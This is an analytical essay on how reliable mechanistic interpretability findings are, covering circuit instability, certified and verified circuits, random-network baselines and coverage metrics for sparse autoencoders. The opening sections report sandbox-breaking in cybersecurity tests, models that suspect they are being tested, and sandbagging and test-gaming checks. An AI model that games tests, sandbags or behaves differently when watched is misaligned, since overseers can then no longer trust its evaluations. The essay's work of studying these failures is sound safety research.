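Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change in rating from "very low" to "low" to incidents during cybersecurity tests. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic relied on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that the model often suspects it is being tested, which makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. A reader cannot tell how much the interpretability research contributed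 to the rating.

### No answer key

Engineers can score crack inspectors because they know where the cracks in their test specimens are, but interpretability researchers rarely have a known answer to check a finding against.

*White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of Anthropic's methods, lists features that Anthropic found in Claude Mythos Preview, including one labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Researchers can check whether the feature is active on text about guilt, and whether amplifying it makes the model write about guilt. Neither check shows whether the model is representing its own conduct as shameful or only recognising a situation in which a person would feel ashamed.

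Anthropic ran into this ambiguity with Opus 5. When the model wrote notes for its own future sessions, the tool described them as "self-preservation". Anthropic did not treat the descriptions as concerning because they read like labels for a type of document and expressed no first-person wish to survive. This judgement about wording may well be right, but nobody could check it against a known answer.

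When researchers have no answer key, they often check whether several judges agree. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another LessWrong post, points out that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions rather than correct judgments.

Researchers can get around part of the problem by planting a behaviour in a model and testing whether auditors find it. They can also measure false alarms by running a method where there is nothing to find. Méloux and colleagues note that interpretability methods are prone to "dead salmon" artifacts, named after a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis appeared to show activity in a dead fish. An untrained network could provide a similar test, because any learned concept a method reports there is a false alarm.

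### Several explanations that fit equally well

If researchers ask only whether an explanation reproduces the model's behaviour, and not whether it is true, several different explanations can pass the test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could, in principle, determine a single value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), an earlier paper led by Méloux, applies this idea to interpretability, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests in use.

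One study found that explanations of simple trained networks were not identifiable, meaning that more than one explanation fit the same network. The researchers tested only two candidate algorithms and found perfect implementations of both in the same network, each in more than one place. They also found many different circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of any one circuit.

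A made-up network with four internal units shows how this can happen. It takes two inputs, A and B, which are each 0 or 1, and answers "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. Its units are:

R = A − B, or 0 if that is negative

S = B − A, or 0 if that is negative

T = A + B

Q = A + B − 1, or 0 if that is negative

The network adds them up as R + S + T − 2Q and answers "yes" if the total is above 0.5.

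| A | B | R + S | T − 2Q | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Suppose one researcher keeps R and S and sets the other two units to zero. The network still gives the right answer for every input, so the researcher concludes that the network detects A without B, or B without A. Another researcher keeps only T and Q, and the network again gives the right answer for every input. This researcher concludes that the network counts how many inputs are 1 and cancels the count when both are. The two circuits have no units in common, and both are perfectly faithful. Both researchers have already tested all four possible inputs, so more data cannot show which circuit is right.

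In a network this small, it is easy to see that both calculations run side by side. In a large model, a researcher who found R and S might never learn about T and Q. If the behaviour were harmful and a developer disabled R and S to remove it, the network would behave exactly as before.

Whether the researcher made an error therefore depends on the wording of the claim. The claim that R and S are enough to produce the behaviour is true, but the claim that the network depends on them is false. A faithfulness score cannot distinguish between the two.

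The ambiguity does little harm if people only want to predict the network's answers on inputs like those already tested, since both circuits predict them correctly. It matters more to safety researchers, who want to change the network's behaviour or predict it on new inputs.

### Which prompts and which models

An error rate also has to be defined over a population. An A-basis strength applies to a particular material made to a given specification. For circuits, the equivalent is a set of prompts. Méloux and colleagues describe the true importance of a connection as its average effect over every prompt the finding is meant to cover and every way of altering those prompts, of which researchers only see a sample.

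Suppose a connection changes a model's output by 0.8 on questions and by nothing on statements, and researchers include a connection in the circuit if its average effect is above 0.3. If half the prompts are questions, the average is 0.4 and they include the connection, but if only a quarter are, the average is 0.2 and they leave it out. Both results are correct for their own prompts, so we can't call either one an error until the researchers specify which prompts the finding covers.

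In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model applies to another. Attention heads are the components that pass information between tokens, and Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token. He used four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, with nine training runs of each.

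The heads appeared at a similar point in training in models of every size, after roughly 2 billion tokens. Their position in the network varied considerably more. A researcher who had studied one run could safely have predicted that another run would develop such heads, but not where they would be. These two predictions have different error rates, although both come from the same finding.

All 36 of Trott's models were trained on the same data, so they give little information about models trained on other data, just as 36 coupons from one batch of metal give little information about other batches.

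### How much error would matter

Aircraft engineers work to fixed limits, such as a minimum margin of safety of zero. Interpretability has no such agreed limit, so researchers who measured an error rate of 20 percent would not know whether it was acceptable.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic's risk decisions are ultimately "a function of vibes", although he thinks most of them turn out well and tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is low. On biological risk, he asks how high a score would have had to be to cross the next threshold. The same question applies to evaluation awareness, where the share of flagged transcripts rose from 36 to 43 percent between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 but the rating stayed the same. A reader cannot tell what share would have changed it.

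A sensible limit would depend on how people use the finding. If an internal signal only helps reviewers choose which transcripts to read, nine false alarms in every ten flags might be tolerable, since each takes a few minutes to check. If a company cites the absence of the signal as a reason to release a model, the miss rate matters much more. The Department of Defense treats missed cracks more strictly than false calls for the same reason.

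### Searches that found nothing

Engineers count an inspector's failed attempts at the 29-crack test as well as the pass. Readers can't count an interpretability researcher's failed attempts if only the successes are published. Suppose a researcher tries 20 wrong labels for an internal signal, each with an independent 5 percent chance of appearing to fit. The chance that at least one appears to fit is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If the researcher publishes only a label that appeared to fit, readers will think the risk of a mistake was 5 percent.

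Anthropic's six themes for Opus 5 were the top categories in its results, and it did not report how many transcripts showed nothing unusual. The same card does report the size of a search that found almost nothing. Anthropic checked 850 transcripts for sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test, and an automated grader flagged 18. In 16 of those, the model had found a way to score extra points by gaming the test and decided against it. Anthropic concluded that it generally saw no sandbagging that would have affected the results. The grader's miss rate is unknown.

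### Whether it is too early to ask

One defence of reporting interpretability findings without an error rate is that they are often hypotheses that other tests can check. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes being causal and falsifiable in its definition of a mechanistic explanation. On this view, a wrong hypothesis wastes little more than the effort of the experiment that disproves it.

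To test whether Opus 5 left out the overlap in the expense audit because it expected a lenient grader, researchers could run the task many times, telling the model in half the runs that a strict reviewer will check for double counting. If the model mentioned the overlap more often in those runs, that would support the finding, and researchers could calculate an ordinary confidence interval for the difference. Anthropic presents the example without such a test.

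Error rates may also be premature because researchers haven't agreed on what to count. Trott describes the field as arguably "pre-paradigmatic" and asks what it means for two models to have the same circuit. Until researchers settle that, they cannot count how often a claim of sameness is wrong. Trott proposes ways to state more exactly which parts of a finding should carry over to other models, and researchers would need to do that before they could measure an error rate. He does not argue against error rates.

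Engineers adopted the 1.5 safety factor without statistics, based on a record of safe flying, which is some reason to be patient about interpretability's missing error rates. But interpretability has no comparable record, because people seldom find out later whether a finding was right.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that everyone who publishes a circuit resample the prompts, as they did, and report how much the circuit changes. They think researchers can start doing this now. It does not require an answer key or an agreed definition of the true circuit.

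The case for waiting is weakest when no other test can check the finding. Anthropic includes its analysis of Opus 5's internals because a sufficiently clever model could fool the behavioural tests. If those tests can be fooled, they can't confirm what the internal analysis shows. The value of a clean result then depends on how often that analysis misses a problem.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden harmful behaviour, and an internal search that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the search catches 90 percent of such behaviours, the chance falls to about 1 percent. If it catches only 20 percent, the chance falls only to about 8 percent.

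## How much a discovered circuit changes when the analysis is repeated

Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling, which is one way to check a circuit when the correct one is unknown. A researcher repeats the search with slightly different prompts or settings and compares the resulting circuits. Strong disagreement is a good reason not to rely on any one of them, but agreement does not prove that they are right, because every search may share the same mistake.

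### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers treat a model as a network of connected components. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that many interpretability studies use, has 32,491 connections when researchers divide it in the usual way.

As described earlier, they score a connection by running the model again with that connection carrying its activity from an altered prompt. In the task of continuing a prompt with a later year, the original might mention 1732 and the altered copy 1701. The researcher measures the output as the probability of later years minus the probability of earlier ones, and the score is the change in that output. Méloux and colleagues write it as

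S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

Here e is the connection, x is the original prompt, x′ is the altered prompt, M is the activity the connection carries, and Y is the model's output. If the output is 0.85 in the normal run and 0.60 with the replacement, the score is −0.25 and the connection matters on this prompt. If the output drops only to 0.84, the connection hardly matters.

Researchers average each connection's score over many prompts, keep the connections whose scores have the largest absolute values, and drop any that lead nowhere. To test the resulting circuit, they usually set every other connection to its value from the altered prompt and measure how well the model still does the task.

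Exact scoring of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts takes about 65 million runs, two for each connection on each prompt. A faster approximation, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates the scores from slopes:

score ≈ slope of the output × change in the connection's activity

Each prompt needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, a calculation that works from the output back through the model and gives the slopes for all the connections at once.

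The estimate is accurate only if the output changes in proportion to the activity. Suppose the output stays at 0.85 for small changes in a connection's activity and then drops sharply. The slope at the original prompt is zero, so the connection scores zero, even though replacing its activity would cause the drop. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the slopes at several points between the original input and the altered one, so the score reflects part of the drop.

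Méloux and colleagues calculated exact scores for GPT-2 small on two tasks and found that a typical connection's score had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its average. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. If two connections have nearly equal averages and the cutoff falls between them, changing a few prompts can change which one is included in the circuit.

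### Measuring the overlap

The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If one circuit contains connections A, B, C and D, and another replaces D with E, they share three of five connections, so changing one connection in four lowers the index from 1 to 0.6.

If two circuits are the same size, an index of 0.56 means they share about 72 percent of their connections. That is far more than chance would produce, since two circuits of 20 connections picked at random from GPT-2 small would almost never share even one.

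If one true circuit exists, the Jaccard index also sets an upper limit on how accurate the discovered circuits can be. One minus the index behaves like a distance, so two circuits that are far apart cannot both be close to the true one. If the average index between circuits is 0.56, their average distance from each other is 0.44, and their average distance from the true circuit must be at least half of that, or 0.22. Their average index with the true circuit is therefore at most 0.78. The index does not set a lower limit on accuracy, because identical circuits could all be wrong.

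### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues used three standard tasks: the later-year task, naming the person who receives something in a short story, and choosing a verb that agrees with a singular or plural noun. They tested GPT-2 small, the larger Llama-3.2-1B, and a version of Llama trained to follow instructions.

For each of their 100 repetitions, the researchers drew a new dataset from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and about 37 percent do not appear at all. The table shows the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits.

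| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | not listed | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Who receives it | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The overall average of 0.56 includes a perfect score for GPT-2 small. That score is not very informative, because the model's verb-agreement circuit had only one connection under most settings. Without it, the average falls to 0.50.

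The researchers suggest that an average index above 0.8, over at least 100 resampled datasets, could be a minimum for calling a circuit stable. They stress that the number is tentative. Only the combination with a single connection reaches this minimum in the table.

A more stable circuit can be less faithful to the full model, so comparing circuits only by their overlap across repeated analyses can favor the less faithful ones. Llama's circuits for verb agreement had an overlap index of 0.66 but gave a different answer from the full model on 80 percent of prompts. In the instruction-following version, the circuits for the later-year task had an index of only 0.33 but disagreed with the full model on 21 percent of prompts.

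When Méloux and colleagues generated fresh datasets or paraphrased the prompts, the circuits overlapped more, with average indices of 0.79 and 0.80. This is surprising, since one would expect new prompts to change a circuit at least as much as redrawing the old ones. They take the overlap as a sign that the general mechanism survives rewording even though individual connections differ.

On the short-story task, Llama-3.2-1B's circuits disagreed with the full model on 66 percent of prompts after resampling, but on only 15 percent with fresh datasets. A gap that large suggests that the experiments differed in more than how the researchers chose the prompts. The average for paraphrasing also leaves out verb agreement, because the researchers did not paraphrase those prompts.

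### Changing the settings

Researchers also have to choose how to estimate the scores, how to average them, and which values to give the connections outside the circuit. Méloux and colleagues ran the analysis on the instruction-following Llama with seven combinations of these choices and compared each resulting circuit with the median circuit of the seven.

On the later-year task, the lowest index was 0.086, for two circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared three. On the short-story task, the lowest was 0.071, for circuits of nine and six connections that shared one. The two later-year circuits were about equally faithful, disagreeing with the full model on 20 and 19 percent of prompts, so faithfulness gave no reason to prefer either. The same was true of the two circuits in the four-unit network in the previous section.

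The settings can also change how closely a single circuit appears to match the full model. Two of the seven combinations of settings returned the same six connections for the short-story task. The circuit's output differed from the full model's on 69 percent of prompts with one way of filling in the rest of the model, and on 82 percent with another.

Some parts of a circuit are more stable than others. Méloux and colleagues varied all the settings together on GPT-2 small and produced 330 circuits for the later-year task. Only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any of them. One connection was in about 92 percent of the circuits, while half of the 464 were in fewer than 10 percent. They acknowledge that the Jaccard index counts every connection equally, and that a measure weighted by importance might show a stable core with a changing periphery.

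They also note that they tested only the EAP family of methods, although they expect similar trouble with any method that averages varying scores and then applies a cutoff. Exact scoring was computationally feasible only on GPT-2 small. All three tasks follow simple linguistic rules, so the results may not carry over to open-ended writing or reasoning, where a safety researcher would most like to use a circuit.

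### Better scores and different wordings

Some of this instability comes from the approximation, and a better approximation reduces it. EAP-IG gives every slope the same weight when combining them. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, introduced CEAP, which instead weights each slope by how much the connection's activity changed during that step.

Suppose a connection's activity goes from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the slope is 0.1, and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, where the slope is 2. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1 by the average slope, which gives 1.05. CEAP multiplies each step's change by its own slope and adds the results, 0.1 × 0.9 and 2 × 0.1, which gives 0.29. This is the better estimate because the steep slope applied to only a tenth of the change. Wu and colleagues prove that, when the output is a sum of separate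 branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by how much replacing each one would change the output, which EAP-IG does not always do.

They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the four resulting circuits, using four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful. The results do not show how far CEAP would raise the 0.56, because Wu and colleagues used different models and searched for a separate circuit for each sentence template.

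Models seem to use different circuits for different wordings, or templates, of the same task, so the templates were analyzed separately. A circuit was found for each of 1,000 prompts, and all the circuits were compared. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups had almost nothing in common. In the other tasks, circuits also depended on the template, both in GPT-2 small and in the similarly small Pythia-160M.

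This is hard to reconcile with the index of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrasing. Their index may be high because they averaged the scores over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit. Suppose half the prompts use connections A and B, and the other half use C and D. Every dataset with the same mixture gives the circuit A, B, C, D, so the overlap is perfect, although no single prompt uses all four connections. Engineers have the same problem when they test coupons from too few batches of metal, because close agreement among those coupons is weak evidence about the next batch.

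If a circuit depends on how a prompt is worded, using it to control the model can have the opposite of the intended effect. In one case, Wu and colleagues found a circuit on one prompt, altered it to encourage plural verbs on another prompt, and got more singular verbs. They argue that finding one complete circuit for a task may be impossible because people can phrase the task in endless ways.

They also tested a possible remedy, using models that other researchers had trained with most of their weights set to zero. This gives smaller circuits and might force a model to use one circuit for every wording. Circuits for different wordings did overlap more in models with fewer nonzero weights. But circuits for entirely different tasks also overlapped more, by a comparable amount, so the models may simply have been reusing the few parts they had left.

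Wu and colleagues call another kind of variation "largely benign". A circuit that is faithful on average can look terrible on particular prompts. Their measure of unfaithfulness is

unfaithfulness = | 1 − circuit's effect / full model's effect |

where the effect is how much the output changes between the altered prompt and the original. If the full model's effect is 0.80 and the circuit's is 0.70, unfaithfulness is 0.125. If the effects are 0.01 and 0.11, the gap is still 0.10, but unfaithfulness is 10. On one real prompt it was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 connections and rose to around 80 when the researchers allowed more. The extreme values mostly occurred on prompts where the full model's effect was close to zero. The benign variation is therefore in the score of a circuit on different prompts, not in which connections the search returns.

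### What certified and verified circuits guarantee

Some researchers have tried to prove that a circuit will not change, at least within stated limits, rather than measure how much it changes. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run an existing search method 1,000 times, randomly deleting part of the dataset each time. They include a component in the circuit only if it appears in nearly all of the runs.

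Their guarantee covers a limited number of edits to the dataset, where an edit means adding, removing or swapping one example. Suppose each run deletes each image with probability 0.6, and somebody adds one new image. In 60 percent of the runs the new image disappears anyway, so adding it can affect at most 40 percent of them. A component that appeared in more than 95 percent of runs must still appear in more than 55 percent, which is a majority. If somebody adds two images, both disappear in only 36 percent of runs, and the majority is no longer certain. In general, r edits are safe if

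pʳ ≥ 1.5 − t

where p is the probability of deleting an example and t is the share of runs in which a component must appear. The researchers used p = 0.6 and t = 0.95 for images, which covers one edit. They report guarantees for up to 59 edits with larger datasets. With the same t, that would mean deleting about 99 percent of the examples in each run.

Anani and colleagues describe the result as 99.9 percent confidence that the decision about each certified component doesn't change. The arithmetic seems to support a slightly weaker claim. If a search always selects a component except when the new image is present, the share of runs that select it falls from 100 to 60 percent. Most runs still select it, but anyone who repeated the procedure on the edited dataset would have to leave it undecided.

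Even 59 edits are a small change compared with resampling, which leaves out about 370 of every 1,000 prompts. The guarantee also doesn't protect against a search method that makes the same mistake on every subset of the data.

On GPT-2 small, the certified circuits did the later-year task and two versions of the short-story task as well as ordinary EAP-IG circuits, with 38 to 75 percent fewer connections, which suggests that many of the unstable connections were unnecessary. The results for images are harder to interpret. On a set of difficult photographs, the full model was right 7 percent of the time and the certified circuits 94 percent, so the circuits were not reproducing the model's behaviour. The researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100 percent.

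A circuit can also match the model on every test input and fail on inputs very close to them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, rule this out for small image classifiers. They use a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's output over a range of inputs. It proves that, for every image in a small region around each test image, the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full model's. As they remove parts of the network, they keep only the changes that pass this check.

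On four image datasets, between 9.5 and 46.5 percent of the circuits checked only on sample images stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. All the verified circuits did, by construction, and they were only slightly larger. For one dataset, finding a verified circuit took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for an ordinary one.

Hadad and colleagues provide a similar guarantee for the values substituted for the rest of the network. Researchers often use zero or an average, and a circuit may work only with that choice. Depending on the dataset, 33 to 63 percent of the circuits found using zeros or averages stayed within the tolerance for every value that the rest of the network could take across the region.

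They also examine what it means for a circuit to be as small as possible. Suppose one unit gives the right answer and two others cancel each other out. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, so a search that tries one removal at a time stops there, even though removing the cancelling pair together would leave a correct one-unit circuit. They prove that, under certain conditions on the guarantees, adding parts to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful, so a simple search avoids this problem.

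| Method | Changes covered | What stays the same | What the guarantee leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified circuits | A limited number of added, removed or swapped examples | Which certified components belong to the circuit | Larger changes to the data, and errors that the search makes every time |
| Verified circuits | Any small change to the test inputs, or to the values that fill in for the rest of the network | The circuit's output, to within a tolerance of the model's | Inputs far from the tested ones, and whether another search would return the same circuit |

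Anyone who wants to use a circuit on a large language model would need both kinds of guarantee, but so far only certification has worked on any language model. Verifiers cannot yet handle large language models, and the largest language model that Anani and colleagues certified was GPT-2 small.

### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can also repeat an analysis on a network where they know there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), another paper from Méloux's group, does this with BERT, a 2018 language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones.

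The researchers fed the random network 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its internal activity and whether each review was positive. Many passed the usual significance test. Among hundreds of correlations, about one in twenty will pass by chance, and a standard correction would remove these. But a probe trained on the random network's activity also predicted the sentiment better than guessing, which is harder to dismiss as luck. Even random layers preserve some information about which words are in a sentence, and a probe can learn that some words are more common in bad reviews.

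The paper therefore proposes comparing each finding with the same analysis on many randomised networks, instead of with guessing:

p = (1 + number of random networks that fit at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 of 100 random networks fit as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The researchers applied the test to probes for three kinds of information:

| What the probe predicts | Trained model compared with guessing | Trained model compared with 100 randomised networks |
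|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Much better in every layer | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Better | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Where a named place is on the map (Pythia-160M) | Much better | Better, most clearly in the final layers |

For the map task, the researchers kept the trained word representations and randomised only the layers above them. The word representations alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in the places' coordinates, and the output of the random layers still accounted for about 38 percent. A researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited the upper layers with information that was mostly in the word representations already.

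When a probe fails the test, it provides no evidence that training put the information in the layer, though the layer may still contain it. An explanation that passes may not be the only one that fits. The researchers themselves call the test a low bar.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests testing circuits as well as probes against randomised models, with faithfulness as the measure of fit for circuits, but its experiments cover only probes. It also cites studies in which sparse autoencoders produced apparently interpretable features from randomly initialised language models, and in which circuit searches on small random networks returned explanations. These results do not give a false alarm rate for circuits in a large trained model. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to run the complete search on many randomised copies of the model and count how often it returned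 a circuit they would have published.

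## How much of a model's computation an explanation covers

A circuit or feature can be real and still account for only a small part of what a model does. Researchers publish several percentages that look like measures of coverage, and it helps to know what each one is a percentage of.

### Variance explained

Researchers most often grade a sparse autoencoder by how well it rebuilds the model's internal activity. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual formula:

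variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activity from its mean)

If the average squared distance between the model's activity and its mean is 50, and the average squared error of the autoencoder's reconstruction is 5, the autoencoder explains 90 percent of the variance. An autoencoder that always returned the mean activity would explain none of it.

The formula gives most weight to concepts that are common or strong. Suppose a model represents 100 concepts in perpendicular directions, and each concept is independently either off or on with strength 1. A concept that is on for a share p of tokens then contributes p × (1 − p) to the variance.

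| | Common concepts | Rare concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 10 | 90 |
| How often each is on | 1 token in 10 | 1 token in 900 |
| Variance from each | 0.09 | 0.0011 |
| Variance from all | 0.90 | 0.10 |

If the ten most common of 100 concepts account for 90 percent of the variance, an autoencoder with perfect features for only those ten explains 90 percent of the variance but captures 10 percent of the concepts. If one of the rare concepts were an intention to deceive, missing it would lower the variance explained by about a tenth of a percentage point.

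Korznikov and colleagues ran a larger version of this test. They generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four autoencoder designs on it. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features and the best recovered 43 percent, almost all of them the most common ones.

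When every feature was equally common, the best design recovered 99.9 percent of them, so autoencoders don't always fail in this way. Another design explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features.

No one has a list of a real model's true features to compare with, so the researchers tried a different check on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They trained autoencoders whose feature directions had to stay within about 37 degrees of random starting directions. These explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for ordinary autoencoders, and scored nearly as well on how easily a feature can be described (0.87 against 0.90). The directions were not purely random, because training could still move them within that limit, but the results suggest that high scores on these measures are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found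 the model's own concepts.

In some models a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance. A few tokens, often including the first one in a text, produce extremely large values along it. If w is that direction's share of the variance, and the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of everything else ≈ reported unexplained share / (1 − w)

Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that this holds to within 0.2 percent. For GPT-2, w is 0.97 and their autoencoder explained 99.6 percent of the variance. Dividing the unexplained 0.4 percent by 1 − w, or 0.03, shows that the autoencoder missed about 13 percent of everything else. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an autoencoder that explained 99.96 percent of the variance left 33 percent of everything else unexplained.

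The two researchers trained these autoencoders themselves, with fairly small dictionaries. The distortion is milder in some published autoencoders, such as Google's Gemma Scope 2, where the unexplained share outside the main direction is about 2.1 times the reported figure. When the researchers removed the main direction before training and added it back afterwards, the remaining error fell by 34 percent for Qwen but by less than 5 percent for the other models they tested.

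### Loss recovered

Researchers can also put the reconstruction back into the model and see how much worse it predicts text. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the formula is

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with the reconstruction − normal loss) / (loss with the layer's signal deleted − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 3.0, deleting the signal raises it to 8.0, and replacing the signal with the reconstruction raises it to 3.5. The loss recovered is 1 − 0.5 / 5.0, or 90 percent. If deletion had raised the loss only to 4.0, the same reconstruction would score 50 percent. A high score may therefore mean only that deleting the signal raises the loss a lot.

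Loss is also an average over tokens. If the reconstruction ruined a behaviour that involves one token in 10,000, adding 5.0 to the loss on each of those tokens, the average loss would rise by 0.0005, and the score in the first example would fall by 0.01 percentage points.

The researchers applied this measure to a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one set of features. They used a 33-million-parameter model that wrote simple children's stories. With all features in use, the score fell from more than 90 percent in the first layer to 13 percent in the last. A larger crosscoder might do better, since this one had only 1,536 features. Reporting the score for one early layer alone would have made the explanation seem much more complete than it was.

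### What the unexplained part contains

The part of a model's activity that a sparse autoencoder misses could consist of concepts that a larger autoencoder would find, or of something that features of this kind can't describe. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides this error into a part that a linear formula can predict from the model's activity and a part that it can't, and trains new autoencoders on each. The autoencoder trained on the unpredictable part had larger errors and less interpretable features, which suggests that this part contains fewer undiscovered concepts. If so, a larger autoencoder would remove only some of the error.

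Researchers can also start from a concept the model clearly knows and look for its feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them in their largest autoencoder. That is a miss rate of about 40 percent for one small set of concepts, and nobody has a comparable figure for concepts that matter to safety.

A missing feature can be hard to notice because narrower ones partly take its place. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all twelve. They also describe feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some cases because more specific features take them over. For example, a feature for American cities might not activate on New York or Los Angeles,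 so someone who used it to detect mentions of American cities would miss two of the most common.

### Influence in attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point in a model but not how the model produced it. To follow the computation, Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder, a network that takes the same input as a model's MLP layers and predicts their output from a small number of active features. MLP layers are the parts of the model that process each token separately. In the "cross-layer" version of the transcoder, a feature can contribute to the output of every later layer.

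The researchers then draw an attribution graph for one prompt, with a node for each token, active feature and likely output, and arrows that show how much each node adds to the next. The transcoder's imitation is imperfect, so they add error nodes to make the totals match the real model. An error node has no incoming arrows, and nobody knows what it represents.

Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines completeness as the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, weighted by the node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of paths from the tokens to the output that pass only through features.

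In a graph with two features, the output might get 60 percent of its input from feature A, 30 percent from feature B and 10 percent from an error node.

| Node | Influence on the output | Input from tokens or features | Input from error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.0 | 90% | 10% |
| Feature A | 0.6 | 50% | 50% |
| Feature B | 0.3 | 80% | 20% |

completeness = (1.0 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8) / (1.0 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 0.76

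replacement = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.54

The replacement score is lower than completeness because an error anywhere along a path excludes the whole path. In a representative graph for an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was similar, at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37. Paths averaged 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder. If a fifth of the influence is lost to errors at every step, longer paths lose more.

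Full graphs are too large to read, so the researchers remove the least influential nodes. In one example, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes left by the default setting, and 0.58 with 27 nodes. The completeness of a full graph therefore overstates how much of the computation a person has examined.

Other researchers use the same names for stricter measures. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) counts a feature towards either score only if the method has sorted it into a labelled group. The scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of the explanation. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* reports that both rose as conversations got longer, and offers several possible reasons without testing them.

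### What the influence scores leave out

These scores leave out part of the computation, because Ameisen and colleagues take as given which tokens each attention head attends to. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" back to a feature on the tokens just after option B, but not to the reason the model chose that option. The missing step created no error node, so a graph could have a perfect score and still omit the most interesting part of the computation.

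The graphs also show only active features. Claude sometimes answers a question because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features, and the suppressed features don't appear unless a researcher already suspects they matter and adds them by hand.

A third problem is that the transcoder might produce the right output by a different method than the original model uses. The researchers replaced all the model's MLP layers with their largest transcoder, without error nodes, and the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, because the researchers kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence.

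An explanation could match a model's most likely next token and still leave out much of the model. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that a small part of a model, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the top of its list of likely next tokens.

Ameisen and colleagues also changed the activity inside both the real model and its stand-in. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Ameisen and colleagues think their circuit descriptions may be accurate at a coarse level, but they see substantial room for improvement.

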